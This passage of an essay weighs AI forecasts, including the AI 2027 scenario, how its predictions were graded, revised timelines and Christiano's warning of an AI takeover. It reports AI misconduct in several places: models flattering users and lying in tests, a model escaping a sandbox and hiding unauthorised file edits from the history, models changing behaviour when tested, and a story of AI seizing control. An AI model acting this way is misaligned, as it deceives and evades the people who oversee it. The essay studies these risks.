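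Nobody knows whether people are good at forecasts of this kind. Concerned participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought. When they spent an hour on the same question, the median fell to 17%, below the group's starting point. Individual estimates ranged from 6% to 90%.

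The 5% figure also applies to only one question at a time. If ten equally good questions were independent, they would together close about 40% of the gap (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Most of the questions were much weaker than the best one, and many overlapped, since an AI that can evade shutdown is more likely to be able to write and release other AIs. But the researchers never asked what participants would believe after several surprises, so the combined effect of events before 2030 could be much larger than 5%.

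Better questions may also exist. The ones used in the debate date from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to improve on them. In a related project, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method in which experts arrange possible events into a branching diagram to find the questions most informative about AI risk.

The participants' behaviour is another reason to be cautious about the 5%. When asked how new AI policies would affect their estimates, concerned participants often predicted little change. Yet within the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to take notice.

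## AI 2027 and the scorecards of AI forecasts

The participants in the 2023 debate had to search for questions whose outcomes might prove one side wrong. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, which supplied many such questions. It is a story with specific dates in which a company builds a superintelligence and may lose control of it. The writers said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and hoped that concrete predictions would let people "evaluate years later who was right".

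### A catastrophe with dates

The story follows an invented company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are clumsy and unreliable. In early 2026 AI starts to automate the company's programming, and during 2027 it takes over the rest of the research. By the end of that year the company has a superintelligence whose goals its makers did not choose. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, people slow down in time to bring the AI under control.

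AI 2027 puts human-level AI in 2027 because its authors considered that the single most likely year. Their median estimates were later, and they did not think the scenario was likely to happen on schedule. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 60% chance that the event comes later. Several newspapers missed this distinction and later reported that the authors had postponed doomsday, which they had never predicted with confidence.

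A detailed story is bound to be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth making even when each is improbable. If a story contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about 1%, so graders have to mark each detail separately.

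Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, already had a record of forecasting AI. In a shorter scenario published in August 2021, he foresaw US controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and AI systems that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the earlier scenario could almost be read as a garbled history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also co-wrote AI 2027, so his praise isn't independent. But the 2021 scenario is a better test of Kokotajlo's ability to forecast AI than any number of questions about elections.

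### The first year's grades

In February 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* expresses each numerical result as a pace, with 1 meaning that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

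| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, the graders put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, though the figure depends on the averaging method. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the graders considered less informative.

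Even a numerical forecast can get very different grades depending on which version of it the grader uses. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by AI 2027's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so a strict grader would use the lower figure.

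The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction, not what AI could do in practice. The most important step in the scenario is AI speeding up AI research. Progress on that measure, called uplift, was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, mainly because its authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This criticism is serious because an AI that does well in tests without speeding up research cannot set off the rapid takeoff that the scenario places in 2027.

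### Later updates and other graders

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the figure to about 75% in a note added to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in what they counted, because they removed the mid-2025 test scores, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the predictions for late-2025 computing power. Excluding these makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it is the wrong way to judge the whole record.

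*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists wrong predictions. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and devotes enormous resources to catching up. The authors saw no sign of this. The story's OpenBrain is secure against criminal hackers and disloyal insiders, but they judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was that secure against current AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI, although they suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

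Todd repeated the 70–90% figure in October and called AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. The figure comes from the authors, so it is not an independent estimate. But Todd also compared revenue, which had exceeded the scenario's projection. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

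An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Events had moved at roughly 80% of the scenario's pace, taking about six months to cover five months of the story. Its writer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the most cautious estimates to the original project and found the story farfetched. A year later, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) listed what it called an unnerving number of parallels between the story and real events. In the story, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic then gave the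 model to only about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain, the company in the story, keeps its best model to itself. The update's writer said he could not count how many of the story's details were right, and a list of parallels always leaves out the details that don't match. He moved his median forecast for when an AI will outperform the best engineers by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

### Which part of the story the grades test

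Nearly all the graded predictions are about how capable AI is and how much money it makes. The scenario becomes a catastrophe only if AI systems also acquire goals of their own and people fail to stop them. The table uses probabilities invented for illustration to compare two views: that AI will try to seize control once it can, and that it will not.

| Observation | Chance if AI will seek control | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio |
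|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: a leading company earns $20 billion a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Behaviour: AI flatters users and sometimes lies in tests | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 1.1 |
| Behaviour: AI hides a forbidden action without prompting | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |

Revenue is no evidence about an AI's goals, since safe products sell too. But capability results can affect estimates of takeover risk indirectly, by changing the estimated chance of fast progress. Suppose someone gives fast progress a 30% chance, and puts the risk of a takeover at 20% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. Their overall estimate is 7.4%. If two years of results are five times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, the chance of fast progress rises to 68% and the overall estimate to about 14%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% however fast AI improves would have no reason to change that estimate after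 the same results.

AI 2027 made fewer predictions about AI behaviour, and some were not risky. It predicted that the leading model of late 2025 would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in contrived demonstrations, would sometimes hide evidence that it had failed. Similar behaviour was already familiar when AI 2027 was published. In February the AI Futures Project itself described its account of how companies train models as an easy prediction.

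A riskier prediction in AI 2027 was that there would be no more public AI incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless a user deliberately provoked them. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may count against it, though users encouraged some of that behaviour. If it does, the miss is hard to interpret. Events were worse than the scenario predicted, but a chatbot that praises Hitler in public is a poor example of the patient deception that the scenario's catastrophe depends on.

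The Mythos tests, as FutureSearch describes them, provide better evidence. Researchers told the model to break out of a restricted environment, and it did. This shows that it could escape, but not that it would try to without being told. In another test, it found a way to edit files it was not supposed to touch and then, without any prompting, kept the changes out of the file history. That comes closer to supporting the story. But a careless system trained to finish tasks might do the same, so the ratio of 2 may be too high.

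The dates for AI 2027's predictions about loss of control have not yet arrived. Its two endings, human survival and extinction, follow the same events up to autumn 2027 and rest on roughly the same premises. Every correct prediction so far therefore fits both endings equally well, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The grades don't show which ending to expect, although they could have discredited the whole story by showing that AI had stalled.

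### Timelines that kept moving

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, changed their forecasts while graders were comparing the scenario with events. The table gives their median dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. It draws on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and, for the last row, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

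| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 they moved their forecasts much further. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected that in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slowed down, a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar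 work before 2028.

A critic could fairly object that these forecasts keep moving. Kokotajlo's median was four or five years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026, so in three years the date came no closer. Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. The run suggests that he was reacting to the news too slowly, since an observer could have guessed which way he would move next.

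The authors also deserve credit for publishing their reasons each time they changed their forecast. They moved their dates later when progress was slower than they expected and earlier when it was faster. In April 2026, for example, they cited the time horizon, which they now thought was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. The original story is still public and graders still use it, so the revisions do not excuse errors in the original forecast.

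But the new forecasts need grading too. The authors had published their most recent model less than three months before the November update, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. If a rival model had given it a 30% chance, the result would favour the rival by more than seven to one. The authors reported this failure themselves and looked for its cause. Anyone who credits them because events overtook their 2025 story should also count against them the 2026 model, which gave such a speed-up a very low probability. The measurement is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

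### The record of those who expected less

The doubters also made predictions, and most of those Todd reviewed erred in the opposite direction. The table gives some of his examples, from forecasts made between December 2024 and late 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
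| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

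Todd includes himself among the people who were wrong. He had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow towards its earlier rate. He was closer on a few questions. For example, he predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which looked about right in October.

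Company leaders did best in his review. He suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less favourable. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as wrong: Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. People who doubted those claims deserve credit for being right.

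The two reviews can differ because the Ledger marks a prediction wrong for missing its deadline by even a few months, while Todd asks how late it was. The Ledger also picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon provide another test of company forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

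In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthrough that came the next year. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy", and he was clearly wrong. The researchers' median of 2054 shows that his doubts were common, but he expressed them with far more confidence.

*AI as Normal Technology*, the main rival to *AI 2027*, also came out in April 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations will take decades to absorb AI, as factories did with electricity, so the economy should change slowly even when AI does impressively well on tests. This has been correct so far, as Todd reports that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. But he and most other forecasters also expected this, so no one deserves much credit for predicting it. If *AI as Normal Technology* gave this outcome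 a 98% chance and *AI 2027* gave it 90%, an undecided reader's confidence in the slow view should rise only from 50% to 52%.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a riskier prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were roughly as good as the best human forecasters. This does not refute the prediction, but it comes closer to doing so, and happened sooner, than their argument would suggest.

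A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 gives the best comparison with forecasters worried about AI. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the SWE-bench score (forecast 88%, actual 81%) and public concern about AI. They underestimated how much three leading companies would together earn a year (forecast $16 billion, actual $30.4 billion).

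In the survey, those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains why that is possible. Ege Erdil, one of the three critics who called the case for extinction unfalsifiable, expects AI to take decades to transform the economy because he thinks test scores reveal less about real work than others believe. His forecast doesn't depend on scores rising slowly, so high scores don't refute it. Fast-growing revenue is some evidence against his view, while the lack of any large effect on jobs supports it.

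The gap between tests and economic effects predates today's chatbots. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Does misjudging progress discredit a low estimate of danger?

Some people give a low estimate of danger mainly because they think powerful AI is far away. Others expect it soon but think people will control it. The first group has to change its estimate when AI improves faster than expected, and the second group does not. Two sceptics can both put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 0.5%:

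| | Chance of powerful AI | Risk if it arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sceptic | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Second sceptic | 90% | 0.56% | 0.5% |

If both become certain that powerful AI is coming, the first sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, to 5%, while the second's rises only to 0.56%. Most sceptics in the 2023 debate were of the second kind, since they too expected very capable AI by 2100. The superforecasters who missed AI's progress in the 2022 tournament may have included more sceptics of the first kind.

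Repeated errors in one direction also raise doubts about the method behind them. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Good forecasters usually start from how fast things have changed in the past and adjust cautiously. The same method leads them to a very low probability of extinction, because humanity has never died out. If the method has repeatedly underestimated AI progress, it deserves less trust on the danger from AI, even though nobody has tested it on that question.

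The argument is weakened because people worried about AI also underestimated its progress. Todd, who takes the danger seriously, expected too little progress in mathematics. Kokotajlo's group gave the speed-up of November 2026 a probability of under 4%. Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad unlikely when they made their wager. If nearly everyone underestimated AI, the error is little help in deciding between the worried and the unworried. It is a reason for both sides to expect less time to prepare, and for sceptics to check how much their low estimates of the risk depended on having decades to spare.

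A forecaster who is wrong about capability also need not be wrong about control in the same way. Someone who underestimated how quickly aircraft would improve in the 1930s might have been right or wrong about whether air traffic control could keep up, and checking would require looking at the control problem itself. For AI, the equivalent question is whether companies catch and correct bad behaviour as their systems improve, and none of the forecasts in Todd's table is about that.

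### Warnings that fall due by 2029

In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He meant that AI systems would make the decisions, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

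Christiano gave shorter-range estimates a few days later in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

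*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board member changed his view because of the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month and METR's finding about Anthropic. Both are evidence about capability, so they support his belief that superintelligence is close more than his belief that people would lose control of it. On control, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. This does not show that they are hiding anything dangerous.

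Suppose nobody slows AI down and November 2029 arrives without a takeover. Christiano gave that outcome a 50% chance, while a sceptic who put the risk of takeover at 1% gave it 99%. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should then lower their confidence in Christiano's from 50% to 34%, which weakens his view but doesn't refute it. A decade without a nuclear explosion counted far more heavily against C. P. Snow's prediction of one, because he had called it a certainty.

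If governments or companies slow AI down, nobody can grade the even-odds forecast, just as nobody could grade the forecast of 510,000 British COVID-19 deaths once the country had locked down. Christiano has called for AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. Such a pause would clearly count as a slowdown, unlike a few delayed product launches. Unless the two sides define a slowdown in advance, they could later disagree about whether one happened during the three years.

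If 2029 passes without a takeover, the reason also matters. If superintelligence has not arrived, Christiano will have been wrong about timing, but his argument about control will be no weaker. If superintelligence has arrived and people still control it, his argument about control will have failed an important test. Suppose he thought a takeover by 2029 was two-thirds likely once superintelligence existed, and a sceptic thought it 5% likely. A reader who had considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should drop to about 26% confidence in Christiano's. Even then, someone would have to show that the AI was not just waiting for a better opportunity.

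The first useful result could come in November 2027, when the year covered by his forecast of superintelligence ends. If superintelligence has arrived by then, the result favours him by about 33 to 1 over someone who gave it a 1% chance. If it has not, and nobody has slowed AI development, an undecided reader's confidence in his view of the timing should fall from 50% to 40%. People can also bet on such dates, because money would still be useful if superintelligence came and the world survived. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but acknowledged that the bet would not suit anyone who expected doom or utopia soon afterwards.

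A series of such warnings would be easier to judge than a single one. If Christiano again gave 50% odds in 2029 for the following three years, and those years also passed quietly without a slowdown, the undecided reader's confidence would fall to about 20%. A third such period would bring it to 11%.
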